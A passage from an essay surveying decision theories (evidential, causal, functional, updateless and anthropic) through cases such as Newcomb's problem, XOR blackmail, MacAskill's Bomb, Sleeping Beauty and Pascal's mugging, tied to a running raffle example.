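|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The two options are equally good when she is 99.9 percent sure that she will take only B. If she adjusts her expectations gradually as she deliberates, she should end up that sure, almost agreeing with the evidentialist. But if she is any surer, CDT recommends taking both.

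Andy Egan's psychopath button case, published in 2007, has a similar structure. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is almost certainly not a psychopath, but he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks pressing it would be irrational. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support this view.

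Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, the present world at 0 and his own death at −1,000. He would be 90 percent confident that he is a psychopath if he pressed, and 0.1 percent confident if he didn't. Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899. Under CDT, Paul uses his present credence that he is a psychopath. If he is 99.9 percent sure that he won't press, that credence is about 0.19 percent, and pressing is worth about +8.

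A causalist can reply that CDT recommends pressing only while Paul is almost sure that he won't. Once his credence that he will press rises above about 1 percent, he should think he is too likely to be a psychopath for pressing to be worthwhile. At 5 percent, the expected value of pressing under CDT is about −36. So if he takes account of his own inclinations as he deliberates, he can't become confident that he will press and still think pressing is a good idea.

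This reply greatly reduces the conflict with Egan but doesn't remove it. Paul's deliberation should end with about a 1 percent credence that he will press, at which point both options are equally good under CDT. *Egan and Agents* objects that repeated changes of mind don't fit the firm judgement that Paul should leave the button alone. If he does press, he should immediately become 90 percent confident that he is killing himself.

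Gallow defends what CDT implies about the value of each option in cases like this, although he thinks the theory's changing advice is a real fault. In his example, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will choose and will meet her there. If she is on her way to Aleppo, Death is there, and she would live if she went to Damascus. A bystander who knew where Death was waiting would see a great difference between the two cities, even if he also knew that the traveller would make the wrong choice. By the same reasoning, if Paul refrains, he is probably not a psychopath and could have pressed the button safely. But if he presses, the mistake will probably kill him, whereas if he refrains, he only misses the chance to make the world modestly better. CDT takes this difference into account only through the credences he has at the time.

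*Egan and Agents* tries to get both kinds of case right by amending EDT. Its first example, taken from Price, is Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. An early stage of a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but chocolate doesn't cause the migraine. The test is whether EDT compares the options correctly if the hidden condition is present, and whether it does so if the condition is absent. Coco's options differ only in the pleasure of the chocolate whether or not a migraine is coming, so EDT misleads him in both cases. EDT would mislead Paul about the danger of pressing only if he is not a psychopath, because if he is one, pressing will kill him, as EDT implies.

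If the test shows that EDT would mislead an agent, she should replace her conditional credences with "fictive" ones, which give the hidden condition the same probability whatever she does. The paper's default for that probability is the average of her real conditional credences. Coco can then eat his chocolate. With the figures above, Paul should act as if he had a 45 percent chance of being a psychopath, so he should not press. In the raffle, you would act as if your ticket had a 45 percent chance of winning on either route, and take the road to save $20.

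The averaging seems arbitrary. If Paul lists a hundred and fifty ways of not pressing as separate options, each with the same 0.1 percent, the average falls to about 0.7 percent and the method recommends pressing again. The paper allows Paul to give more weight to the credence that protects him from disaster, but his decision then comes from his caution rather than from the average.

### Advance knowledge of a chance event

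The predictors so far have based their predictions on the agent's past. Lewis set aside cases involving news from the future, but Gallow argues that these cases create no new problem for CDT. He calls a belief about the future "foreknowledge" if the future events themselves cause it, as when an oracle has seen them.

His test case is a fair coin and a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. An oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. You should obviously decline, but some versions of CDT imply that you should bet. The result depends on how the theory answers the question of what would happen if you bet:

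| If you bet, the coin | Value of betting, given the tip |
|---|---|
| would have a one-half chance of heads, whatever actually happens | +$25 |
| would land as it actually does if you in fact bet, and otherwise would have a one-half chance of heads | $25 − $75 × P(you bet) |
| would land as it actually does | −$50 |

Gallow adopts the last answer, because your bet has no influence on the coin. We made the same judgement about ticket 17. The chance of tails is still one half, but you know that the coin will land tails, and that it would do so whether or not you bet.

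Suppose the oracle instead gives you a conditional tip, that the coin will land heads if and only if you bet. EDT now values the bet at $100. Under Gallow's version of CDT, your credence in heads equals your credence that you will bet, so the value of betting is $150 × P(you bet) − $50. This is positive if you think you are more than one-third likely to bet. If you are undecided and think you are equally likely to bet or not, the bet is worth $25, the same as before the tip.

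The same is true however rare the event is, because an undecided person who becomes certain of "E if and only if A" keeps a credence in E equal to its original chance. The oracle's tip doesn't change what CDT recommends for her, even though she is certain that she will win if she bets. A causalist can consistently say that anyone who declines would have lost by betting. But this is perhaps the hardest of CDT's implications about foreknowledge to accept.

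In the raffle you hold the ticket whichever route you take, so Gallow's CDT recommends the road whatever you expect to do. He discusses a case with the same structure, in which Santa has given you one gift and your sister another. One contains a toy and the other coal. An oracle says that the toy is in whichever gift you will put a purely decorative sticker on. According to Gallow, you have no reason to prefer putting the sticker on your own gift, because it doesn't change what is in either one.

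Christopher Hitchcock, whose causal theory differs from Gallow's, would put the sticker on his own gift. On Gallow's theory, you update your credences on the tip and then ask what the act would cause. On Hitchcock's, you first suppose that you intervene to do the act and only then update on the tip. If you suppose that you walk by the river, your ticket starts with its usual one chance in ten thousand, but the tip then makes the win certain. If you suppose that you take the road, the tip makes the loss certain. So someone can reject EDT's advice about the smoking gene and still walk by the river.

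Gallow objects by imagining that your sister would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and that you can see the toy inside it. She will have the toy whether or not she pays. This is a good argument about gifts that Santa wrapped last night, but it is less persuasive about a draw that hasn't happened, because nobody can see the result while you decide unless they too can see the future.

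Stern goes further than Hitchcock and holds the foreknowledge fixed when he considers each act. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke, since the damage is certain. Gallow adds the assumption that smoking is practically the only thing that blackens lungs. If you smoke, you know that your lungs will blacken, but you don't know that they would have blackened anyway. If you don't smoke, the oracle was probably wrong or you misheard her. Gallow also points out that Stern's rule, strangely, permits you to take $1 when you could take $100, if the oracle has said that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed, you end up $100 richer whichever sum you take.

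Other tips make CDT's advice depend on what you expect to do. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow, with a 90 percent chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10 percent chance if he doesn't. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he values his life at ten times his savings, CDT recommends buying the armour when he is more than 20 percent confident that he will buy it, and otherwise recommends keeping the money. Gallow says that this is the same problem as the cake, and that an ordinary predictor can produce it without news from the future. His argument defends CDT against the charge that foreknowledge refutes it, but doesn't solve the older problem.

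Richard Bradley's *Chance as a Guide to Life* suggests another way for causalists to think about such tips. Under its main principle, if two acts can each lead only to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and you know the chances, you should choose the act that gives the good outcome the higher chance. A natural extension to more outcomes favours the road, because your chance of the prize is the same on either route and you keep the $20 by taking the road.

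But Bradley adds that it is rational to follow the chances only if they reflect at least as much information as you have. He also thinks you should never be certain of something while believing that its present chance may be below 1. If crystal balls worked, he would conclude that present chances depend on future facts. So a sufficiently reliable tip could mean that your ticket has a high chance of winning given the river and a low one given the road, and his principle would then recommend the river. Gallow thinks the chance stays the same. This disagreement doesn't affect what you should do in a bet on a coin that will certainly land tails, but it might in the raffle.

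### Whether the causal facts can settle the dispute

All these arguments assume that we know what the act causes and what would have happened otherwise. Price and Liu challenge this assumption with their dilemma about how to define causation. For example, a causalist who defines causation by what it is rational to do can't then use that definition to decide between the river and the road.

Price and Liu extend the dilemma to counterfactuals with an example from Dummett. A psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes, depending on how many he predicted Smith would open. Smith opens both and gets £20. Jones tells him he should have opened only one, and Smith replies that he would then have got only £10. But Jones can answer that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought that ordinary usage probably favoured Smith, but that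 this was irrelevant to what it is rational to do. Price and Liu think Dummett should have defended Jones's claim, because the correct counterfactual is as much in dispute as the correct choice.

Price and Liu suggest looking first at who ends up better off. People who give up smoking because they fear the smoking gene get cancer as often as people who smoke, and they miss out on the pleasure. Everyone can see that this strategy fails, even if they disagree about causation. But in Dummett's original example, those who say "Click!" before opening their letters do get fewer bills. People who followed EDT in Muggsy and Coco's position would not do better, so those cases do little to support the causalist's advice about a genuinely reliable tip.

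The causalist's best answer is probably the principle, which Price and Liu themselves mention, that an act is not rational if you can know in advance that you would have done better by doing something else. If you walk by the river and win, Gallow can say you knew that you would have been $20 better off taking the road. Price and Liu would deny that you knew this. The ticket 17 example makes Gallow's claim seem natural, but there nobody had evidence that the draw was correlated with the purchase.

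### When the past settles the choice

Arif Ahmed has devised cases in which the link between the act and the event is a matter of strict necessity. You are certain that the world is deterministic, so that its past state and its laws together fix everything you do. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws require you to keep your arm down. You can raise your arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

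| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Your choice has no causal influence on yesterday or on the laws. If p is your credence in P, a standard version of CDT values raising your arm at $11p − $1 and keeping it down at $11p − $10. So it recommends raising your arm, which it values $9 higher whatever p is. But P is certainly false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, and certainly true if you keep it down, so you win $1. Ahmed thinks you should keep it down, and Kment agrees.

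This is a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's, because the $10 prize is impossible, rather than just unlikely, given yesterday's state and the actual laws. No possible world with that state and those laws contains both your raised arm and the truth of P. CDT's answer depends on assuming that, if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small exception to the laws would have occurred. A causalist might instead assume that the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. That gives the right answer here, but the wrong one in a second bet from Kment with the same payoffs.

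In another of Ahmed's cases, you are confident that a certain deterministic law L is true, and your only goal is to assert something true. According to CDT, denying L is at least as good as asserting it. Suppose L is true and you assert it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and your denial would have been correct.

Kment thinks causation matters to rational choice because you should hold fixed all the facts your decision doesn't affect, including the laws and the past, and ask which option is best given those facts. In the arm-raising case, one such fact is that you can't raise your arm if P is true. CDT violates Kment's rule because it counts the $10 prize as a possible result of raising your arm.

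If the facts your choice doesn't affect leave both options open, Kment's theory works like CDT. If they allow only one, you can't ask what the other would lead to while holding all of them fixed. Kment therefore evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts, which gives the same result as EDT. Someone who doesn't know whether the past and the laws settle her choice should average the two assessments, weighting them by her beliefs about whether they do.

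A simplified calculation for the raffle shows what this could mean. Suppose the weight on EDT equals your credence w that the past and the laws settle your route, and that the tip is equally good evidence either way. The river is $44,980 better according to EDT and $20 worse according to CDT, so its weighted average advantage is $45,000w − $20. This is positive if w is more than about 0.0004, so you would prefer the road only if you were almost certain that your route is not predetermined.

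Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem. He has to reject the general rule that you should prefer an option that is better no matter what the facts outside your influence are. He also doesn't claim to have solved Egan's case. His theory deals well with Ahmed's bets, where predetermination is part of the example, but it seems odd that a ticket-holder deciding how to walk home should need an opinion about determinism.

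## The case for choosing a policy instead of an act

EDT and CDT both evaluate your walk from your position after hearing the tip. On a third view, you should choose the rule for responding to tips like your friend's that does best over all the situations in which you might use it, or in which somebody might predict that you would. On this view, you should keep to that rule even when something you have just learned makes another act look better.

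### The output of a procedure

The best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. She should ask which output of that function would have the best results, given that other parts of the world may also compute it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. It makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different sum. They call this connection subjunctive dependence. The calculators might also both be pink, but that would be a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

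In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent, so his prediction and her choice depend on the same function. When she imagines taking both boxes, she should also imagine that he foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. The smoking gene isn't a model of anybody's reasoning, so she can imagine smoking without imagining different genes. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, whereas standard EDT and CDT each recommend only one of the two.

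Let x be what the agent has observed and F her decision function. The expression "do(...)" means setting something to a value and changing only what depends on it. Each theory chooses the act a with the highest expected utility, given:

- EDT: x, and the act is a
- CDT: x, and do(the act is a)
- FDT: do(F(x) is a)

Under EDT and CDT, the agent first updates her beliefs on x. Under FDT, x only identifies which output of F she is choosing.

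### Ignoring what you can see

The difference between choosing a policy and choosing an act matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if he predicts that the agent will take just that box when she sees the money in it. Suppose she sees the million. EDT and CDT both recommend also taking the $1,000 in the other box, because she already knows what the boxes contain.

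Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate. Someone whose rule is to take one box if they see the million, and both if they don't, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Someone who always takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ideas that FDT combines. One is a logical notion of causation, in which your choice determines what everything computing the same function will do. The other is "updatelessness", which the paper credits to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. An updateless agent chooses a rule covering every observation she might make, without first updating on the one she has made.

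They show the difference with a dilemma involving a twin who runs identical code, much like Carlsmith's case of the perfect copy. Cooperating corresponds to sending the million, and defecting corresponds to taking the thousand.

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | take both | cooperate |
| CDT | take both | defect |
| FDT with updating | take both | cooperate |
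| Updateless EDT | take one | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | take one | defect |
| FDT | take one | cooperate |

An updateless follower of CDT leaves the $1,000 because the predictor studied her rule before filling the boxes, so her rule is an ordinary cause of what is in them. She still defects against her twin, because changing her own rule would not physically change the twin's. She would need the logical notion of causation to justify cooperating.

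Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for ignoring an observation like the visible million. A follower of EDT or CDT who knew about the transparent boxes in advance would gladly bind herself to take only one. They think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave as if you had. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, which is strange because the information it blocks is free and accurate.

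They also point out that many people reject this reasoning about boxes but accept it in a story from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to town only if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once you are in town, EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. A driver who knows this will leave you in the desert. The payoffs have the same structure as in the transparent boxes case, but many people think you should pay. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the apparent inconsistency. They think it is rational to bind yourself to paying if you can, and also rational to keep the money if you haven't.

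### The blackmail letter

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which EDT's response to an observation seems clearly wrong. It is now known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

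- You have no termites, and you will pay.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Suppose that one house in 1,000 has termites and that the predictor never makes a mistake.

Let A be refusing to pay and E be the infestation. Anyone who gets the letter can be certain that E is true if and only if she does A. Under EDT, refusing is worth −$1,000,000 and paying is worth −$1,000, so she should pay. But how she would respond also determines when she gets a letter:

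| Your rule | If you have termites (1 in 1,000) | If you don't (999 in 1,000) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, lose $1,000 | $1,999 |
| Refuse | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $1,000 |

Among a million homeowners, about a thousand have termites, whether their policy is to pay or to refuse when they get a letter. If they would all pay, the predictor writes to the 999,000 without termites and collects $999 million. If they would all refuse, she writes only to the thousand with termites and collects nothing.

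Among people who receive the letter, those who pay are much better off than those who refuse, since the payers all have sound houses and the refusers all have termites. An evidentialist can correctly point this out in reply, but the predictor produced the difference by choosing whom to write to, just as the truthful stranger did in the raffle.

Self-knowledge doesn't help a follower of EDT here. If she was undecided before the letter came, she should now be 99.9 percent sure she is about to pay, and she still has the same reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say she can avoid paying only if she is already certain she won't, because EDT then doesn't consider paying as an option.

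The losses are more lopsided in the original version. An artificial agent that trades stocks assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter demands $100 million. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose you refuse and then find termites. According to CDT, if you had paid, you would still have had the letter and the termites, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, if you had been disposed to pay, the predictor would not have sent the letter. Under both theories the termites would have been there anyway, so the case is an argument against EDT but not for FDT over CDT. An updateless follower of EDT would refuse too, because before any letter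 arrives she compares the expected cost of a policy of paying, $1,999, with that of a policy of refusing, $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT with updating intuitively disagrees with EDT about this letter, which would mean that it recommends refusing. Whether it does seems to depend on the order of two steps, as in Gallow and Hitchcock's disagreement about foreknowledge. If you learn from the letter first and then ask what your choice would change, you refuse, because your choice doesn't affect whether you have termites. If you first suppose that you refuse, and that the predictor therefore foresaw it, and then take the letter into account, you become certain that you have termites, so you would pay.

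### Choosing a rule for the raffle

The truthful stranger's letter about the raffle works the same way, except that the rare event is good. We assume he knows how you would respond to his letter. If your rule is to take the river path when he writes, he writes only if your ticket is going to win. You therefore lose an hour one time in 10,000, at an expected cost of a fifth of a cent. If your rule is to take the road, he writes only if your ticket is going to lose. You win one time in 10,000 under either rule, so the rule of taking the road is very slightly better.

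Someone who has just opened the letter and follows EDT values the walk at $49,980 and the road at $0. If we judge rules instead of single acts, she is making the same mistake as the person who pays the blackmailer. Her mistake costs much less, because her rule loses money only when the rare event happens, while the blackmailer's victim pays whenever the rare event doesn't happen.

If somebody has modelled your decision-making and rigged the draw to match, FDT recommends the river, because the draw depends on your decision function. FDT and EDT then assign the walk the same value.

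The case of a friend with a crystal ball is harder. If the draw would come out the same whatever you decided, and only her tip depends on your route, then your rule affects when she gives you the tip, as with the stranger's letters, and you should take the road. But if the draw itself somehow depends on your decision, you should walk. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning about such dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how an agent could learn this, even in principle.

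Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it uses only the ordinary correlation between rules and results. You should follow such tips if people who follow them win more raffles overall than people who ignore them. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking case.

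### When the predictor has made a mistake

Choosing by rule becomes harder to defend if you know you are in the rare situation where your rule does badly. In another blackmail case, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that you should follow the rule anyway. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information about you, costing you $1,000,000, unless you send her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts this for 0.09 percent of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of $900, while someone who would pay always loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after you have received the demand and can infer that the blackmailer has misjudged you. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, it would recommend paying.

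The philosopher William MacAskill argues this point with a case called Bomb, which *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes and responds to. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict anything about you again.

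Let A be taking the left box and E be an error by the predictor. You know what she predicted, so E happens if and only if you do A. Without the note, the probability of E is 10⁻²⁴. If you take the left box, you can be certain that E has happened and that you are about to die as a result.

FDT recommends the left box. Someone whose rule is to take it even when she sees a bomb there will almost always find no bomb, and will keep both her life and her $100. If her rule is instead to take the right box on seeing a bomb, she will almost always see one and pay $100. If she values her life at D dollars, the first rule has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars and the second costs almost exactly $100, so the first is cheaper unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

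MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Roughly, if you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the option with the better one. You can see the bomb, so you are choosing between burning to death and losing $100. EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100.

The defence replies that this objection judges the rule by the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares the objection to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. The comparison supports adopting the rule in advance, but passengers don't know when they board that the plane will crash. The person in Bomb is more like someone who sees that a wing has come off and boards anyway because planes are generally safe.

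MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have confused the question of which decision procedure is best for an agent to have with the question of which act is right. A disposition to take the left box is a good one to have, but that doesn't settle what you should do when you see the bomb. The defence is that the theory is meant to get an agent the most utility over her lifetime, even if it makes odd recommendations about particular acts. That purpose is coherent, but defending the theory this way means conceding much of MacAskill's point. He has also set up the case so that you can't gain anything later by having the disposition.

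Another reply to MacAskill is that the situation may not be real. One commenter on the defence argues that, if your policy is to take the left box, the scene with the bomb happens almost only in the predictor's simulation. Another objects that whatever is happening to you is real by definition. The first commenter answers that you would seem to see the bomb whenever anything, including the simulation, ran your decision procedure on that input, so seeing it doesn't show that it is there.

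If you might be the simulation, you have an ordinary causal reason to take the left box, because your choice could save the real person $100. But MacAskill could stipulate that you know you are not the simulation. FDT would still recommend the left box then, so appealing to the simulation doesn't remove the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs.

The quoted description also leaves open what the simulated person sees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that, in problems with visible predictions, the predictor should forecast what the agent would do on seeing a specific observation. If the simulation shows an empty left box, anyone would take it, so the predictor leaves the bomb out unless she makes an error. Her prediction then doesn't depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb, so even FDT recommends paying the $100 if you see one. It recommends taking the left box despite the bomb only if the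 simulation also shows the bomb.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It gives the negative of each answer if people there read the sign as we do, but it does the same arithmetic as ours in a different notation if they read the sign the opposite way. The defence replies that both calculators contain the same sub-calculation however anyone reads them. This seems to answer the calculator example, but a predictor who guesses your choice from your nationality or past habits may share very little with your reasoning. The defence accepts that FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses nationality alone.

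### Linked decisions instead of observer probabilities

The policy view has also been extended to cases like Adam's deer, where there is no predictor. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks what an agent should do when she doesn't know which observer she is, without first asking what probabilities she should assign. He describes his anthropic decision theory (ADT) as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for such cases.

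Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be one half, as SSA implies, or one third, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) implies. Armstrong instead supposes that each time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and he asks how much she should be willing to pay for it.

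Let the price be x. Since Beauty can't tell the days apart, she will make the same choice each time.

- If she wants to maximise the total gain, the coupon is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x. She should pay up to two thirds of a pound.
- If she treats each waking as a separate person and wants to maximise their average gain, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x. She should pay up to half a pound.

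The coin has a one-half chance of heads in both calculations. Beauty bets like a follower of SIA if she cares about the total and like a follower of SSA if she cares about the average. We therefore can't infer her credence from her bets unless we know how she values the results for her other self.

The theory extends to agents who aren't identical through what Armstrong calls a linking, a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. Identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma who believe that they will choose alike will both cooperate, so their belief will be correct, but if they believe that they will choose differently, they will both defect, so their belief will be false. A follower of ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility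 using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* applies this to Adam and Eve, using coupons that pay out if they have descendants and coupons that pay out if they don't. The same method works for Lazy Adam. Suppose he has made his plan, the figures are the same as before, and he can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the deer comes.

| What Adam cares about | Most he should pay |
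|---|---|
| Only himself | £0.0001 |
| The total welfare of everyone who ever lives | £0.0001 |
| The average welfare of everyone who ever lives | £0.99999 |
| Only himself, but he keeps a commitment he made before he knew who he was | £0.99999 |

If Adam cares about the average, a gain counts for a lot when he shares the world with only one other person. A loss counts for almost nothing when there are two billion people. The most he should pay solves

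0.0001 × (1 − x)/2 = 0.9999 × x/2,000,000,000

and the answer is the same 0.99999 that SSA gave as his credence in the deer. The last row of the table gives the same equation because a selfish person who might turn out to be anyone is far more likely to be Adam in the small population. Armstrong imagines rational babies who know what worlds are possible but not yet which person they are. They could commit themselves to bets that seem strange once they find out, but without such commitments a selfish Adam should bet at the ordinary odds.

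SSA's puzzling dependence on a reference class is also easier to understand as a dependence on whom Adam cares about. If there are a million people on another planet, the most the average-minded Adam should pay falls to about £0.17, which matches SSA's credence when those people count as observers. He needs to know about them because he cares about an average that includes them.

*Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, a later post by Armstrong, treats UN++ in the same way. If gamma ray bursts hurt the present population, creating a vast number of new people who are otherwise just as happy dilutes the effect on average happiness. A UN++ that cares about the average therefore has a reason to make the plan without believing that it makes the bursts less likely. The same concern could lead Adam to plan for billions of children, so that the burden of one morning's hunting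 hardly affects the average. The oddness of this reason comes from caring about averages. The original Adam wanted only his own dinner, so ADT gives him no reason to think the plan will help.

Armstrong also uses bets to reconstruct the doomsday argument. Let X be an event that would let humanity survive, and Y an unrelated event with the same probability p. Suppose that Ω people will ever live if X happens and ω people otherwise, where ω is much smaller. To someone who cares about average welfare, a coupon that pays £1 on X is worth p/Ω, and one that pays £1 on Y is worth

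p × (p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω)

If p is one half and the totals are 100 trillion and 100 billion, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much. She bets as if she expected extinction, although she considers X and Y equally likely, because she values money more in a world where fewer people share it.

A critic quoted in *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems* objects that ADT counts utilities instead of using probabilities and therefore breaks the axioms of expected utility. This seems wrong about the agents above, who weight each outcome by its ordinary probability. A commenter on Armstrong's later post makes the better objection that the doomsday argument is about what to believe. According to that argument, your birth rank makes an early end more likely, whatever your attitude to average welfare. Someone else could have a reason to place the same bets, but that doesn't show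 whether the inference is sound.

Armstrong replies that these probabilities mean nothing until you say how to count mistakes among your copies. If you count every mistaken waking, Beauty should give heads one third, and if you average the mistakes within each run of the experiment, she should give it one half. But there is exactly one Adam whether or not the deer comes, so under either way of counting he should give the deer a probability of one in 10,000.

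## The case for distrusting the evidence

EDT, CDT and the policy view all apply to someone who already believes that E is likely if she does A. Another response is that she should hardly ever believe this. People are sometimes mistaken or dishonest, and a false report is usually much more probable than an event with one chance in ten thousand, let alone one in a billion. On this view, she should decide how much to trust her evidence before she chooses a decision theory.

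### A tip about a lottery ticket

Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has one chance in a hundred million of winning $10,000,000. Its expected value is ten cents, so you normally wouldn't buy it. A stranger then tells you that it will win if you buy it. Buying it doesn't affect which number is drawn, so he is in effect predicting that the ticket's number will be drawn. EDT and CDT give the same advice here, and you only have to work out how much to trust him.

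Suppose people like him always give this tip about a winning ticket, but also give it about one losing ticket in a thousand. If they assessed all hundred million tickets, they would recommend the winner and about 100,000 losers. Your credence that this ticket will win should therefore be about 1 in 100,000. That makes the ticket worth about $100, so you should buy it even though you should be 99.999 percent sure that the tip is false.

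| Share of losing tickets that get the tip | Credence that this one will win | Expected value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 100 million | $0.10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 100 | about $99,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2 | about $5,000,000 |

Winning is a serious possibility only in the last two rows, but buying is worthwhile whenever the stranger would recommend fewer than one in ten losing tickets. So the evidence can be worth acting on even if a sceptic is right that it leaves E very improbable.

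The false-tip rate is easy to misunderstand. If only one in a thousand of the tips people hear were false, you would be 99.9 percent likely to win. But for tips to be that reliable in this lottery, the tipsters would have to recommend fewer than one in a hundred billion losing tickets.

Asking why anyone would give you the tip is more useful. A seller on commission might say the same about every ticket, which puts you in the top row. A swindler may be more likely to lie about a large prize than a small one, and people often repeat a story because it is exciting, whether or not it is likely. If the false-tip rate rose in proportion to the prize, a bigger prize would not make the ticket more valuable.

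### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging in 2007. He named it after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In the mugging, a poorly dressed man asks you for five dollars and claims to run our world as a computer simulation. In return, he promises to use his powers to save n people in his other simulations. Here A is paying him, and E is his saving the n people.

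If he is telling the truth, your payment causes him to save them, so EDT and CDT agree in this case. Both theories multiply n by the probability that paying will lead him to save them. They recommend paying if the result is worth more than five dollars, and he can make n as large as he likes.

The obvious reply is that bigger promises are less believable. This helps only if your credence falls at least as fast as n grows. One standard way to set prior probabilities penalises complexity, giving a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ. Every 20 extra bits then lowers the prior by a factor of about a million. This deals with a promise to save a googol people (10¹⁰⁰), because any hypothesis that needs more than 332 bits has a prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full description of the man's home universe and his motives could easily need that many.

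But he could promise to save a googolplex lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. The complexity penalty would offset this number only if his story took more than a googol bits to describe, and a googolplex can be described in one sentence. In general, numbers can grow much faster than the complexity of describing them. An agent who sets her priors this way and puts no limit on the value of saving lives should therefore pay him. She will also have trouble with choices that involve no mugger, because less probable hypotheses about what an act might lead to can keep adding more to its expected value than more probable ones, so that the total never converges to a finite number.

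Yudkowsky argues that the chance of the man killing a googolplex people if you pay him cancels out the chance of him saving that many only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. A man who offers to save people is presumably at least slightly more likely to save them than to kill them, and with stakes this large, a slight difference is enough to favor paying him.

### The leverage penalty

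Yudkowsky's preferred solution develops a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. If one person decides the fate of n others, a person picked at random from that world has about one chance in n of being the one who decides. Your prior probability of being able to affect n people should therefore shrink as n grows. Yudkowsky calls this reduction a leverage penalty.

Suppose the prior is 1/n and you then get evidence with a likelihood ratio of R. Your credence that you can save n people becomes

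R / (R + n − 1)

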